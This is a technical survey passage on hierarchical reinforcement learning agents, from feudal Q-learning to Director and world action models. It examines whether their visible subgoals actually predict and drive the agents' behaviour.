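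Dayan and Hinton point out that a worker doesn't need to "understand" its commands at the start. A command means whatever the worker learns to do in response to it. In the maze, "east" comes to mean east because the designers reward the worker for that command only when the agent enters the area to the east.

On a 32-by-32 maze, the feudal agent was slower than ordinary Q-learning at first, because many of its early moves didn't carry out any command, but it later became much faster. The same happened after Dayan and Hinton moved the goal. They had hardly tuned either agent, though, and advise care with the comparison. The hierarchy also led the agent to take a worse route from one square, where it went north instead of south because of how the designers had divided the grid.

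### A subgoal drawn on the screen

In *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016) replaced the tables of values with deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate Q-values from images. Their agent, h-DQN, has one for the manager and another for the worker. They tested it on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an explorer has to climb down ladders and get past a skull to fetch a key, then open a door. The key earns 100 points and the door earns 300. An agent that moves at random almost never reaches the key, so it has no reward to learn from, and an ordinary deep Q-network scored 0.

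The h-DQN manager receives the last four screens and picks an object, such as the key, a ladder or a door. The worker receives the same four screens and a fifth image that marks where the chosen object is. It keeps control until the explorer reaches the object or dies. Each network moves its estimate towards a target:

worker: Q₁(s, a; g) → r + γ maxₐ′ Q₁(s′, a′; g)

manager: Q₂(s, g) → F + γ max_g′ Q₂(s′, g′)

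In the worker's target, *r* is the intrinsic reward for reaching the object. In the manager's target, *F* is the total game points earned while the worker was in control, and *s′* is the state in which the worker stopped. Both networks use ordinary Q-learning, the worker over movements and the manager over subgoals. Because of reward hiding, the worker never receives game points, so its values can reflect how close the explorer is to the key, but only the manager's values can reflect whether getting the key helps earn game points.

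For the first 2.3 million steps, the manager picked objects at random and only the worker learned. Both then learned together for about 2 million more steps, after which the agent earned around 400 points per game, enough for the key and a door. The random phase is also a reason to expect faithful subgoals. The cleaning robot could ignore its subgoal because the battery level always predicted it. But in this game, nothing on the screen predicted the manager's random choices, so a worker that ignored the mark would have missed much of its reward.

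In one test game, the manager chose the key first, and the explorer ran into the skull. The manager then chose the bottom-right ladder, the key and the top-right door, and the explorer reached all three. This sequence is easy to follow, but the agent was still making one choice in ten at random, so a viewer can't tell whether the first attempt at the key was a misjudgement or an accident. The subgoals were readable because people had defined the possible ones, as with the taxi, this time through an object detector that Kulkarni and colleagues built for the game.

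### Subgoals as directions in a learned space

*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero et al., 2017) describes an agent that learns its own subgoals. The manager maps each screen to a point in a learned abstract space. A subgoal is a direction in that space in which the worker should move the state over the next ten steps or so. The worker's intrinsic reward is the average, over the last ten steps, of the cosine similarity between the direction given at each step and the state's movement since that step. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

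The manager learns by this rule:

change in g ∝ A × ∇ cos(s₍t+c₎ − s₍t₎, g)

Here *c* is the number of steps, and *A* is how much better the outcome was than the manager had estimated. The update turns the subgoal towards the direction in which the state actually moved if *A* is positive, and away from that direction if *A* is negative. The rule assumes that the worker will learn to follow the directions it gets.

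Vezhnevets and colleagues decided against passing the worker's corrections back into the manager, which would have trained the two as a single network, because this would deprive the subgoals of "any semantic meaning". A subgoal would then be just a set of internal numbers that could take any form that helped the worker. When they tested this approach, the agent scored lower.

"FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning" relaxes reward hiding. Its worker maximises the game reward plus a weighted intrinsic reward, and it did better than a worker with only the intrinsic reward. This makes the subgoal a weaker guide for an observer, since the worker may leave the subgoal's direction to collect points elsewhere. The manager's output always has some influence on the action, because the worker's network multiplies by it and can't replace it with a constant. But a subgoal can influence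 behaviour without driving it in the way it appears to. The worker also acts on the sum of roughly the last ten subgoals, so a person who reads only the latest one misses most of the context.

People can't directly interpret a direction in a learned space, so Vezhnevets and colleagues used two methods to work out what the subgoals meant. In one, they took the subgoal at each step of Montezuma's Revenge and searched the rest of the game for the screen that best matched its direction. A few screens recurred often, and two of them showed roughly the ladder and the key that Kulkarni and colleagues had chosen by hand. This suggests that the subgoals are meaningful, but the search finds a best match even for a meaningless direction, so the only evidence is how often the same screens recur.

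The other method is closer to a test of faithfulness. In the submarine game Seaquest, the researchers took a subgoal from an earlier game, fed it to the worker throughout a new game, and mapped where the submarine went. Different subgoals sent it to different areas, and one made it surface for air. But they named each subgoal after seeing what it did, so the experiment didn't test whether anyone could have predicted the behaviour from the subgoal.

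### A subgoal whose value keeps changing

A small example shows why it is hard for both levels to learn at the same time. A corridor has cells numbered 0 to 6. The agent starts at cell 0, loses 1 point on every step, even when it stands still, and earns 10 points for reaching the exit at cell 6. Rewards are not discounted. The manager sets cell 3 as the first subgoal and the exit as the second.

With a competent worker, the agent loses 3 points on the trip to cell 3. The rest of the task is worth 10 − 3 = 7, so the value of the subgoal at cell 0 is −3 + 7 = 4. If the worker stands still once on the way to cell 3, the value is −4 + 7 = 3. The corridor, the subgoal and the reward are the same in both cases, so the difference in value comes only from the worker.

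The quantity the manager is estimating therefore changes as the worker learns. Its estimate of 3 was right at first but becomes wrong when the worker improves. Researchers call this problem non-stationarity, and Klissarov and colleagues still list it among the field's open challenges.

Stored experience makes the problem worse. Most of these agents keep records of past trips and learn from them many times, because new experience is hard to collect. Suppose that early in training the manager set cell 3 as the goal and allowed five steps, and the worker moved to cell 1 and stood still for the other four. In the record, choosing cell 3 lost 5 points and left the worker in cell 1. Long after the worker has learned to reach cell 3, this record still lowers the manager's estimate of cell 3 as a goal.

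Dayan and Hinton updated a manager's values only when the levels below had achieved the subgoals it set. This discards a lot of experience, particularly early in training, when workers fail most of the time. Later methods keep the failed attempts and change the subgoals recorded for them.

### Relabelling old subgoals

Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called HIRO and tested it on a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant". The manager's subgoal is a change in the robot's position and posture, which a person can picture as a second robot standing where the first one should be. The worker's intrinsic reward is the usual negative distance to that target. Before the manager learns from an old trip, HIRO corrects the record as follows:

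1. It lists ten candidate subgoals. These are the original one, the change that actually took place, and eight random variations on that change.
2. For each candidate, it works out what the current worker would have done in every state along the recorded trip.
3. It compares those actions with the recorded ones, and picks the candidate with the smallest total squared difference.
4. It puts that candidate in the record in place of the original subgoal.

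In the corridor, the improved worker would no longer stop at cell 1 if its subgoal were cell 3, but it would if its subgoal were cell 1. HIRO therefore changes the record to "set cell 1, lost 5 points, ended at cell 1", which matches what the current worker would do.

The best policies HIRO learned within ten million steps succeeded 99 per cent of the time in Ant Maze, a U-shaped corridor. They succeeded 92 per cent in Ant Push, where the robot must push a block out of its way, and 66 per cent in Ant Fall, where it must push a block into a chasm and walk across. Without relabelling, the agent did quite well on the easier tasks but clearly worse on Ant Push and Ant Fall.

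Nachum and colleagues also tried training the worker first and then freezing it, which stops the target from moving. This helped in a simple apple-gathering task but hurt performance in the harder tasks, where the worker needs new movements as the robot reaches new places.

When the researchers replaced the positions and postures with a learned representation like that of FeUdal Networks, success fell to zero in all three navigation tasks. They think this is because a worker whose subgoal is a plain position gets useful rewards from the start of training, whereas subgoals in a learned space are meaningless until the agent has learned that space. In these tasks, the more readable subgoals also worked better for learning. But the ant receives its position and joint angles as numbers, and an agent that plays Atari games from the screen isn't given such a description.

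### Hindsight and subgoal tests

*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) describes Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), which trains each level as if the level below were already perfect. A perfect worker doesn't change, so the manager's learning target stays fixed. The agent has no perfect worker to learn from, so HAC imitates one with three kinds of altered or additional record.

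A hindsight action record replaces the manager's subgoal with the state that the worker reached. For example, if a robot has five moves to reach a subgoal and ends somewhere else, the manager learns from a record in which that other place was the subgoal and the worker reached it. The manager also loses 1 point for each subgoal it sets until the task is done, however many steps the worker takes. In the corridor, a wasted step on the way to cell 3 would therefore not change the manager's value, as long as the worker arrived within its five steps.

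HAC creates a hindsight goal record by replacing the goal of the whole trajectory with a state that the agent reached. Every trajectory therefore produces at least one example of success, even if the agent never got near the original goal.

These records include only subgoals that the worker reached, so the manager learns nothing about places that are too far away, and its network may give them high values by accident. HAC therefore tests some of the subgoals by having the worker follow its current policy without the random variation it normally uses to explore. If the worker fails to reach a subgoal within a limit of five moves, the manager receives a penalty of −5 for setting it.

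Tests lower the value of an out-of-range subgoal to −5 and have little effect on the value of one the worker can already reach. A subgoal that only a better worker could reach gets a value in between. Levy and colleagues expect this to stay close to the optimistic value, because tests are much rarer than hindsight records.

HAC clearly outperformed HIRO on three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, reaching with a robot arm and walking to a target. Levy and colleagues suggest that HIRO's manager may not learn anything useful until its worker is good. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) criticizes HAC instead, because its altered subgoals suit the past worker and not the current one. In the corridor, HAC would record that setting cell 1 as the subgoal leads to cell 1 because an early worker happened to stop there, without checking whether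 the current worker would.

### What the altered records hide

Suppose an engineer wants to know why the manager avoids cell 3, and looks at what it learned from the failed trip to cell 1:

| Method | What the manager learns from the trip | Worker that its values assume |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Setting cell 3 led to cell 1 | A mixture of all past workers |
| Feudal learning | Nothing | One that carries out its commands |
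| HIRO | Setting cell 1 led to cell 1 | The current worker |
| HAC | Setting cell 1 led to cell 1 and, if this was a test, setting cell 3 earned −5 | Mostly a perfect worker |

The training records in HIRO and HAC no longer show which subgoals the manager set, except that HAC keeps a missed subgoal if it was part of a test. An engineer who used HAC's other records to count how often the worker reached its subgoals would wrongly find that it never failed. Keeping a separate log of the original subgoals would prevent this mistake and add little overhead.

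The values need similar care, because each one depends on both the subgoal and the worker the manager assumes. Suppose the current worker wastes a step on the way to cell 3 but goes straight to cell 2, and makes no mistakes after that. A manager that assumes this worker gives cell 3 a value of 3 and cell 2 a value of 4, so it chooses cell 2 as the subgoal. The choice reflects the worker's weakness in reaching cell 3 rather than anything special about cell 2. A manager that assumes a perfect worker gives both cells a value of 4, so its values don't show that the current worker will lose a point by going through cell 3.

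### Subgoals that the worker can reach

Another approach is to give the manager a reason to set subgoals that suit its worker. In *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues (2019) add the worker's expected intrinsic reward to the manager's objective:

manager's objective = expected task reward + λ × worker's expected intrinsic reward

The weight λ sets how much the worker's success counts, and it ranged from 0.005 to 0.02 in their experiments. Unlike Vezhnevets and colleagues, they let the worker's corrections pass back into the manager. The subgoals keep their meaning because the intrinsic reward still measures whether the worker achieved them.

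They compared this with an ordinary manager-worker agent, using ten training runs for each. In Ant Gather, where the robot earns a point for each apple and loses one for each bomb, the cooperative agent scored 4.10 and the ordinary one 3.04. In a traffic task, where the agent controls some of the cars on a one-lane highway and tries to smooth out stop-and-go waves, the cooperative agent scored 4,546 and the ordinary one 3,852. In a task where a two-legged robot dribbles a football, the cooperative agent needed half as many steps as HIRO. HAC didn't solve that task, so its earlier advantage over HIRO evidently doesn't hold everywhere.

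In Ant Gather, a small weight λ raised the worker's intrinsic reward without improving the task score. A moderate weight slowed learning at first but gave better results later, and a large one slowed or stopped learning. Kreidieh and colleagues also found that the manager was learning with a worker whose behaviour changed less, so the manager's target moved more slowly.

When the worker reaches its subgoals more often, an observer can better predict from the current subgoal where the agent will be. This can happen because the worker gets better at following the manager, or because the manager learns to set subgoals that the worker was going to reach anyway. In the second case, the subgoals predict behaviour accurately but have little effect on it. Intrinsic reward is high in both cases, but researchers can tell them apart by overwriting the subgoal and checking whether the worker's behaviour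 changes.

*S3* (Srivastava and Jerath, 2026) trains the manager to prefer predictable subgoals. For example, a worker might or might not squeeze through a narrow doorway but will almost certainly reach a nearby junction. Both places are reachable, but the manager prefers the junction. A separate network learns to predict the range of states in which the worker may end up after being given a subgoal, and the manager is penalized more when those states are more spread out.

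Srivastava and Jerath trained each agent for five million steps, with five runs per task, and compared S3 with HIRO and with HRAC, a method that limits subgoals to places within reach:

| Task | S3 | HIRO | HRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Fall | 37.4% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| Ant Push | 18.6% | 13.4% | 18.0% |
| Ant Maze | 82.7% | 79.0% | 83.2% |

S3's only clear gain is in Ant Fall, where a badly placed block ruins the attempt. The differences in the other two tasks are smaller than the uncertainty in the results. HIRO also did far worse here than in its designers' own tests, which allowed up to twice as much training. So S3 may learn faster than HIRO in Ant Fall without performing better after more training.

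Observers also want predictable outcomes, but the penalty in S3 measures only their spread, not their distance from the subgoal. A worker that always ended up two metres to the left of its subgoal would incur no penalty. In Ant Push, the predicted outcomes gathered around the subgoal as training went on. But across 50 test runs of the same task, the manager's subgoals were scattered on both sides of the block, while the robot kept to a smooth arc around the left. Watching the robot would therefore have been a better way to predict its route than reading its subgoals. Srivastava and Jerath explain that the manager kept replanning to avoid risky pushes.

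### What the hierarchy contributes

These agents solve tasks on which ordinary agents make almost no progress. In their 2019 study, Nachum and colleagues used four ant tasks to test whether the agents succeed because they reason in subgoals, and traced most of the benefit to exploration instead.

In their main experiment, they trained an ordinary single-level agent, which they called a shadow agent, alongside a hierarchical HIRO agent. The shadow agent took 30 per cent of its training data from the HIRO agent's experience and the rest from its own. If subgoals make a task easier to learn, the shadow agent should have fallen behind, since it had to learn everything in terms of joint movements. It performed about as well as the HIRO agent in three tasks and slightly worse in Ant Maze. To do this, it also needed to add up the rewards of several steps in each update, and three steps worked best.

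They then removed the hierarchy from exploration as well. One method trained two ordinary agents, one to do the task and one to walk to random places, and switched between them at random every few steps. Another trained five agents on the task and switched among those. Each method matched the hierarchical agent in three of the four tasks. Switching worked better when each agent stayed in control for several steps, so the benefit seems to come largely from keeping to one behavior long enough to reach new places.

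The study covers only a few designs and one kind of robot, and Nachum and colleagues note that they didn't test transfer to new tasks. There is some evidence that hierarchy helps with transfer. Vezhnevets and colleagues trained an agent to play Atari games in which every action lasted four frames, then moved it to a version in which it chose an action at every frame. After further training, it did better than agents that had started from scratch. The transfer helped it in every game they tried, but helped an ordinary agent in only one. What the manager had learned about where to go may have remained useful after the change in how the worker moved, although the experiment transferred both levels together.

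The exploration result means that a person can't infer subgoals from skilful behaviour. The shadow agent has no subgoals, but it and the hierarchical agent may both walk around the block, push it aside and go on to the target. An onlooker could describe both agents as following the same three subgoals.

Even if the hierarchical agent's subgoals helped during training only by sending the robot to new places, they may still steer the worker in the finished agent, because the worker takes them as input. Only the overwriting test can show whether they affect the worker's behavior.

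Even a subgoal that steers the worker is only one choice, not a plan. In Montezuma's Revenge, h-DQN's manager chose each object only after the attempt at the previous one had ended. The resulting sequence of ladder, key and door looks planned, but while the explorer was heading for the ladder, the manager had a value for going there and had not yet chosen the key or the door.

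## Subgoals shown as points and pictures in Dot-to-Dot and Director

Researchers usually design manager-worker agents to learn well, and work out afterwards what the subgoals mean. Beyret, Shafti and Faisal (2019) designed *Dot-to-Dot* both to learn well and to help a person working next to a robot understand what it is doing. The manager marks with a dot where an object should go next, and the worker tries to move the object there.

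Dot-to-Dot tests its agent on three simulated tasks. In FetchPush, a robot arm with its gripper closed pushes a cube to a target on a table. In FetchPickAndPlace, the arm can grip the cube, and the target is in the air. In HandManipulateBlock, the Shadow Hand, a robot hand with 24 joints, turns a cube until it faces the right way.

### How both levels learn from misses

The manager receives the state and the final goal, and sets a subgoal of the same kind as the goal. The subgoal is a position for the cube in the arm tasks and an orientation in the hand task. The worker has a limited number of steps to reach it. The manager then sets the next subgoal, whether or not the worker succeeded.

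An untrained arm hardly ever gets a cube all the way across a table, but it can learn to reach nearby places much more easily. At the beginning of training, the manager therefore ignores the final goal and picks a random point near the cube:

subgoal = current position of the cube + random noise

A learned network gradually takes over this choice, except for the last subgoal of each attempt, which the designers force to equal the final goal. When they left the final goal out of these early attempts, training was inefficient. They think this was because the agent never tried to reach it.

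Suppose the cube has to move 40 cm along a line. The manager sets a subgoal at 6 cm, and the worker pushes the cube to 10 cm. The last subgoal is the goal itself, at 40 cm, but the worker only gets the cube to 15 cm, so it has missed both subgoals. Hindsight replay, which HAC also uses, still makes the attempt useful by changing the recorded goals. The worker can learn how to push a cube to 10 cm, and the manager can learn that 6 cm is a good first subgoal when the final goal is 15 cm.

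HAC would have changed the manager's subgoal to 10 cm, where the cube ended up. Dot-to-Dot keeps the subgoal and changes the final goal, so the manager learns what result each subgoal leads to, even when the two differ. This training doesn't require the cube to pass through the dot.

Beyret and colleagues trained each agent with five random seeds on the two arm tasks. Dot-to-Dot learned slightly more slowly than a single-level agent with hindsight replay on FetchPush, and slightly faster on the harder FetchPickAndPlace. A single-level agent without hindsight replay solved neither task in the time allowed. So hindsight replay probably accounts for most of the success, and the hierarchy mainly adds a subgoal that people can see. For the Shadow Hand, they present only stills from one episode and report no success rate.

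The illustrated arm episodes have only one intermediate subgoal because the table is so small. A viewer sees a green dot about halfway to the target and then a second dot on the target. The viewer can learn about the manager only from the halfway dot, because the designers fixed the other one. In FetchPush, the halfway dot was on the tabletop, although the manager could have put it inside the table or in mid-air. The manager learned to avoid those places because attempts that used them earned very little reward.

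### A map of the manager's values

A dot shows which subgoal the manager chose, but not the values it assigned to the alternatives. To show those values, Beyret and colleagues put the cube in one corner of the FetchPush table and the goal in the opposite corner. They calculated the manager's Q-value for a subgoal at each point on a grid across the table and coloured the points by value.

The manager's subgoal is the point with the highest value. After one epoch of training, the values were all similar, but slightly higher near the goal. This makes sense, because a subgoal near the goal is the most likely to lead to an early success. After training, the values varied much more, and the highest were about halfway between the cube and the goal.

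The trained map supports the claim that the manager learned a notion of distance, since its values are higher at halfway points than near either end. If the worker has equal time for each half of the trip, a subgoal in the middle also keeps either half from being too long. Beyret and colleagues also write that this notion accounts for friction and the dynamics of pushing. A single map of an open table can't show that, because distance alone would pick out the same area. They could have tested it by making part of the table rougher and checking whether the area moved.

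The maps cover only one arrangement of cube and goal. The task also suits them unusually well, because the cube stays on the tabletop and a flat picture can include nearly every sensible subgoal. A map for the Shadow Hand would need three dimensions, because a cube can turn about three axes. Like other explanations based on values, the maps show which subgoals the manager rates highly but not why. Nobody tested whether the dots or the maps help people predict the robot's movements.

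### Destinations and steering signals

In the Shadow Hand episode, the hand began turning the cube towards the first subgoal but ran out of time. The subgoal then switched to the final orientation. The cube was already closer to that orientation, with its yellow side in the right place, and the hand completed the task. Beyret and colleagues conclude that a subgoal can help even if the worker misses it. That is plausible, but the hand might have turned the cube the same way if its subgoal had been the final orientation from the start. Testing this would have required running the same episode without the first subgoal.

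The episode shows that a subgoal can be either a destination, which is a state the worker should reach, or a steering signal, which is useful because of the movement it causes. Someone who sees a steering signal can predict which direction the worker will move, but will be badly wrong about where it stops if they mistake the signal for a destination.

The dots in Dot-to-Dot look like destinations, but the manager's training also allows it to use them as steering signals. If a dot is a destination, a viewer can predict where the cube will be in a few seconds and treat a miss as a fault. A steering signal lets the viewer predict only the direction of movement, so a miss means very little. As future work, Beyret and colleagues suggest subgoals that lead the agent in a direction but that it doesn't have to achieve, which would look the same on the screen.

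### How Director makes a subgoal

Dot-to-Dot receives the cube's position as numbers, so people can read its subgoals directly. *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes Director, an agent that receives camera images and has to learn its own representation of states. Director can then turn its subgoals back into images for people to view.

Director first learns a world model, a set of neural networks that predict what will happen next. One network compresses the images seen so far into a state of 1,024 numbers. Others predict the next state from the current state and action, estimate the reward, and turn a state back into an image. The manager and worker train on short sequences of states that the world model predicts. These sequences always use the current worker, so Director doesn't need to correct old subgoals as HIRO does.

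Choosing 1,024 numbers at once would be very hard for the manager, so Director learns a goal autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress each state into a short code and expand the code back into a state. A code consists of eight choices with eight options each, giving about 16.8 million possible codes. The autoencoder learns to reproduce states that the agent has visited.

When the agent acts, it repeats these steps:

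1. The manager picks a code.
2. The autoencoder expands the code into a full state, *g*, which is the subgoal.
3. The worker receives the current state and *g*, and chooses movements for eight steps.

The world model can turn *g* into an image so that a person can see the subgoal. This doesn't affect the agent, because the worker acts on the 1,024 numbers and never receives the image.

The two levels have separate rewards. The manager learns to maximize the task reward plus a smaller bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, which Director recognises because the autoencoder reproduces them badly. It keeps one value estimate for the task reward and another for the bonus, and after scaling gives them weights of 1 and 0.1. The worker's only reward is its similarity to the subgoal:

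worker's reward = (g · s′) / m²

Here *s′* is the state the worker has reached, and *m* is the length of *g* or *s′*, whichever is longer. The reward is 1 when the two states are identical. If they point in the same direction but one is half as long as the other, the reward is 0.5.

The worker has its own value function, which estimates the rewards it would earn later if the subgoal stayed the same. The worker can therefore learn to head for places more than eight steps away, and the manager often chooses the most distant subgoals that the worker can achieve. As a result, the robot may not match each picture by the time the manager chooses again.

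Director did well on tasks where rewards are rare. Hafner and colleagues tested it in four mazes where a four-legged robot sees through its own camera and earns a reward only at the goal. Director learned to reach the goal in all four, while DreamerV2, a similar agent without a hierarchy, succeeded only in the smallest. Director has less of an advantage on tasks that need quick, precise movements. *On the benefits of pixel-based hierarchical policies for task generalization* (2024) notes that Director does not beat other agents at making a four-legged robot run.

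### Taking the pictures literally

In one maze, the pictures showed a purple wall in the middle, then the object that gives the reward, then a brown wall behind it. The robot went to each in turn. Anyone can follow this route and use each picture to predict where the robot will go next. But Hafner and colleagues noticed that the manager used fewer intermediate subgoals as training went on and the worker could travel further, so the pictures revealed less of the route as the agent improved.

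Other cases don't fit a literal reading as well:

| What the picture shows | What a viewer might expect | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| A purple wall in a maze | The robot will go to the wall | It went there |
| A higher score in the video game Pong | The player will score | It outplayed its opponent |
| A humanoid robot with its arms open | The robot will hold this pose | It jumped forward energetically |
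| Balloons in a room with certain wall textures | The agent will find balloons in a room like that | It reached balloons whatever the walls looked like |

The Pong subgoal is readable, and the agent achieves it. But it hardly helps a viewer, who already knows that the aim is to score. The same picture would suit almost any moment of the match, and it doesn't show whether the paddle is about to move up or down. Hafner and colleagues found that managers often set such undemanding subgoals when a task is easy for the worker to learn.

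The humanoid's subgoal has the opposite problem. It would help someone who had learned from experience that open arms mean a jump, but mislead someone who took it literally. If the pose only serves to steer the worker, the manager chose it because the robot moves forward when the worker tries to match it. Replacing it with another pose might change the behaviour, but that wouldn't mean the picture accurately shows the jump.

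In the balloon game, the worker responded to one part of the picture and ignored the rest. Hafner and colleagues see this as a strength because the worker focused on what it could achieve, but a viewer has to guess which part matters. They suggest that a future manager could also mark the parts of the state relevant to the subgoal. These marks would also help viewers if the agent could display them.

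All these interpretations come from the researchers. They didn't test the pictures on other people or swap one subgoal for another to see whether the behaviour changed. The worker has an incentive to follow its subgoals because it is rewarded only for doing so. Even so, it could ignore a subgoal in situations where the manager always makes the same choice, as in the example of the cleaning robot with the battery. Hafner and colleagues also gave the worker some of the task reward, which raised scores to the level of DreamerV2 but added another incentive to depart from the subgoal.

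### Two subgoals with the same picture

Another possible explanation for the humanoid's jump is that its subgoal included speed. A Director state can include how fast things are moving, which a still image can't show. The subgoal may have been "arms open and moving forward fast", with the jump as a way of reaching it. Hafner and colleagues think it likely that some of the walking robots' subgoals include high forward speeds.

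A simplified example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a state has only two numbers, one for posture and one for speed. An upright robot is (1, 0) if it is standing still and (1, 1) if it is moving. As subgoals, these two states give the same picture of an upright robot, but Director's formula rewards the worker differently:

| State the worker reaches | Reward if the subgoal is (1, 0) | Reward if the subgoal is (1, 1) |
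|---|---|---|
| Upright and still, (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Upright and moving, (1, 1) | 0.5 | 1 |

The worker does best by standing still with one subgoal and by moving with the other, but nobody could tell from the picture which to expect. For the humanoid, a researcher could change only the speed in the subgoal and see whether the robot stopped jumping. If it stopped, the picture was an incomplete view of a destination. If it kept jumping, the pose was probably working as a steering signal.

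The picture also depends on the accuracy of the world model. Schiewer, Subramoney and Wiskott (2024), in *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning*, built a related agent with a world model at each level. Its main weakness was that the upper level learned to exploit errors in its model, choosing actions that worked in the model's predictions but not in the real task. Director's manager also learns from predictions, so it could do the same. The picture might not reveal this, because the same world model would produce it.

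Hafner and colleagues suggest that people could use the pictures to investigate failures, or to step in when a subgoal looks worrying. This should work best for subgoals like the purple wall. An observer who stopped the humanoid whenever its picture looked odd would interrupt it while it was walking well.

### Subgoals that the worker has no time to reach

Director's manager can turn any code into a subgoal, even if the worker can't reach it from its current state. To address this, Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri (2025), in *Multi-Resolution Skills for HRL Agents*, trained separate modules to propose states 8, 16, 32 or 64 steps ahead. Another module proposes states without any limit, as in Director. The manager chooses which module to use each time it sets a subgoal.

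The new agent scored 866 at making a simulated cheetah run, compared with 435 for Director, and 925 with a four-legged robot, compared with Director's 719. It could also give viewers a rough idea of how far ahead each picture is. Without this, viewers couldn't tell whether a picture of a robot in mid-stride shows where the robot will be in a moment or much later.

However, the manager still replaces the subgoal every eight steps, so a worker whose subgoal is 64 steps away usually gets a new one long before reaching it. To test how much the distance mattered, Sharma and colleagues made a trained agent use only one module at a time throughout. The 64-step subgoals gave a higher average score than the 8-step ones in all eight tasks. For the running four-legged robot, the averages were 887 and 298, respectively.

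The only subgoals that the worker had time to reach gave worse results than subgoals it would rarely reach. This suggests that the distant subgoals worked as steering signals. Another possible explanation is that the manager, which normally switches between modules, had learned to use the 8-step module only in certain situations.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate the advantage of distant subgoals with a simulated point that follows a path by aiming at positions further along it. When the point aims at a nearby position, it wobbles, because a small error in that position changes its heading a lot. The same error in a distant position has little effect on the heading, so the point moves smoothly. However, it also cuts the corners, so a viewer who expected it to stay on the path would be wrong about its route at every bend.

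### Replacing one subgoal with another

Two studies from 2026 come closer to testing whether a visible subgoal drives behaviour. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a robot arm whose manager and worker both plan by trying out actions in a world model. The manager receives a picture of the finished task and searches for a few large movements that would achieve it. The state it predicts after the first movement is the worker's subgoal. As in Director, a decoder can turn this state into a picture, but only so that people can see it.

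In one experiment, the researchers replaced the manager's subgoals with hand-prepared images of the point where the arm should grasp the object. The success rate rose from 70 to 80 per cent for moving a cup and from 60 to 80 per cent for moving a box. A worker that planned directly for the final picture, without a manager, never succeeded at either task, but it succeeded 80 per cent of the time when given the hand-prepared images. The subgoal therefore has a large effect on what the worker does.

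The same study found that when the manager described each large movement with more numbers, its predicted pictures became sharper, but its subgoals became harder for the worker to reach. Four numbers worked best on the arm. The pictures were blurrier with four, but they often still showed the direction of movement or whether the gripper was touching the object.

In *PILOT* (2026), Liu, Cui and Desingh use real pictures as subgoals from the start. Their manager is a video model that receives a camera image and an instruction, such as to put a cup in a bowl, and generates a video of the robot doing it. Six evenly spaced frames from the video become the subgoals. For each frame, the worker searches for movements that its world model predicts will make the scene look more like the frame. After two attempts, it moves on to the next frame, even if the scene doesn't match yet.

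These subgoals can't contain a hidden speed, because the worker receives only the frame from the manager. The worker's success also depends on the frames. Liu and colleagues replaced them with frames from an expert's successful run and left the worker unchanged. The success rate rose from 53 to 83 per cent on the longest problems in a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into position, and from 60 to 88 per cent on a set of ten household tasks.

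In both studies, however, the new subgoals led to the same final goal as the old ones. The studies therefore show that good subgoals help the worker, but not that it would follow a subgoal that led to a different goal. A stronger test would give PILOT a frame with the cup in a different bowl. It isn't clear what the robot would do, because the worker starts its search from movements suggested by a separate policy. That policy receives the written instruction but not the frame, so it would still favour the original bowl.

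PILOT also shows that a correct picture of what a robot is trying to do may reveal little about whether it will succeed. Liu and colleagues inspected the videos for four tasks with a real robot arm, and every video showed the task ending in success. The robot succeeded in 55 of 80 trials, so someone who predicted the result from the video would have been wrong in the other 25.

### Damaging the picture

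Researchers have altered generated pictures more directly in world action models. In these, a single model predicts both future images and the robot's movements, without a separate manager and worker. In some designs, the movements can depend on the images. A person could easily mistake the predicted images for the robot's plan.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, altered these predictions while the robot was acting. In one test, they mixed random noise into the internal representation of the future images. Even the strongest noise changed the movements by less than 1 per cent and had no substantial effect on success. In another test, they reversed the order of the two predicted moments without changing their content. This reduced success by 6 to 11 per cent in familiar conditions, and by 24 to 32 per cent when they changed things like the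 lighting or camera angle.

The movements therefore depended on the predicted future, but much more on its order than on its exact content. A viewer would probably pay most attention to the content, such as which object the hand is about to touch. The noise test may understate the role of content, because it only blurred the predicted future, and enough of the original may have survived to guide the robot. Tang and colleagues didn't test predictions that showed the hand reaching for the wrong object.

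Some robots may not need to generate pictures while they act. *Fast-WAM* (2026) suggests that learning to predict video is useful mainly during training, and describes a model that skips the prediction afterwards. *Utility-WAM* (2026) reports that predicted images help with long tasks, make little difference to standard ones and cause severe failures in tasks that need precision. Its robot generates images only when it predicts they will improve its movements, which cuts video generation by up to 75.5 per cent. This makes the robot faster, but a person may have no picture to check for most of its decisions.

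## Explaining one action by the subgoal it serves

A viewer can tell from a picture of a purple wall where Director's robot is heading, but not why it just stepped left. A one-step explanation gives reasons for one action but doesn't explicitly show what the agent will do next. Rietz, Magg and colleagues (2022) combined the two kinds of explanation in *Hierarchical goals contextualize local reward decomposition explanations*. Their navigation agent shows its current subgoal and splits the value of each possible step into parts that a person can name.

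### One value for each kind of reward

MAXQ splits a value according to when the reward arrives, during a subtask or after it. Reward decomposition splits it by kind of reward. Take a robot that has to drive to a target without going too near an obstacle. After each step, an ordinary agent would receive a single number that combines a charge for its distance from the target with a penalty for being close to the obstacle. With reward decomposition, the agent receives the two numbers separately and learns a Q-function for each:

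Q(s, a) = Q_target(s, a) + Q_obstacle(s, a)

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) shows that the components add up to the ordinary Q-value because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. This holds only if all the components describe the same policy.

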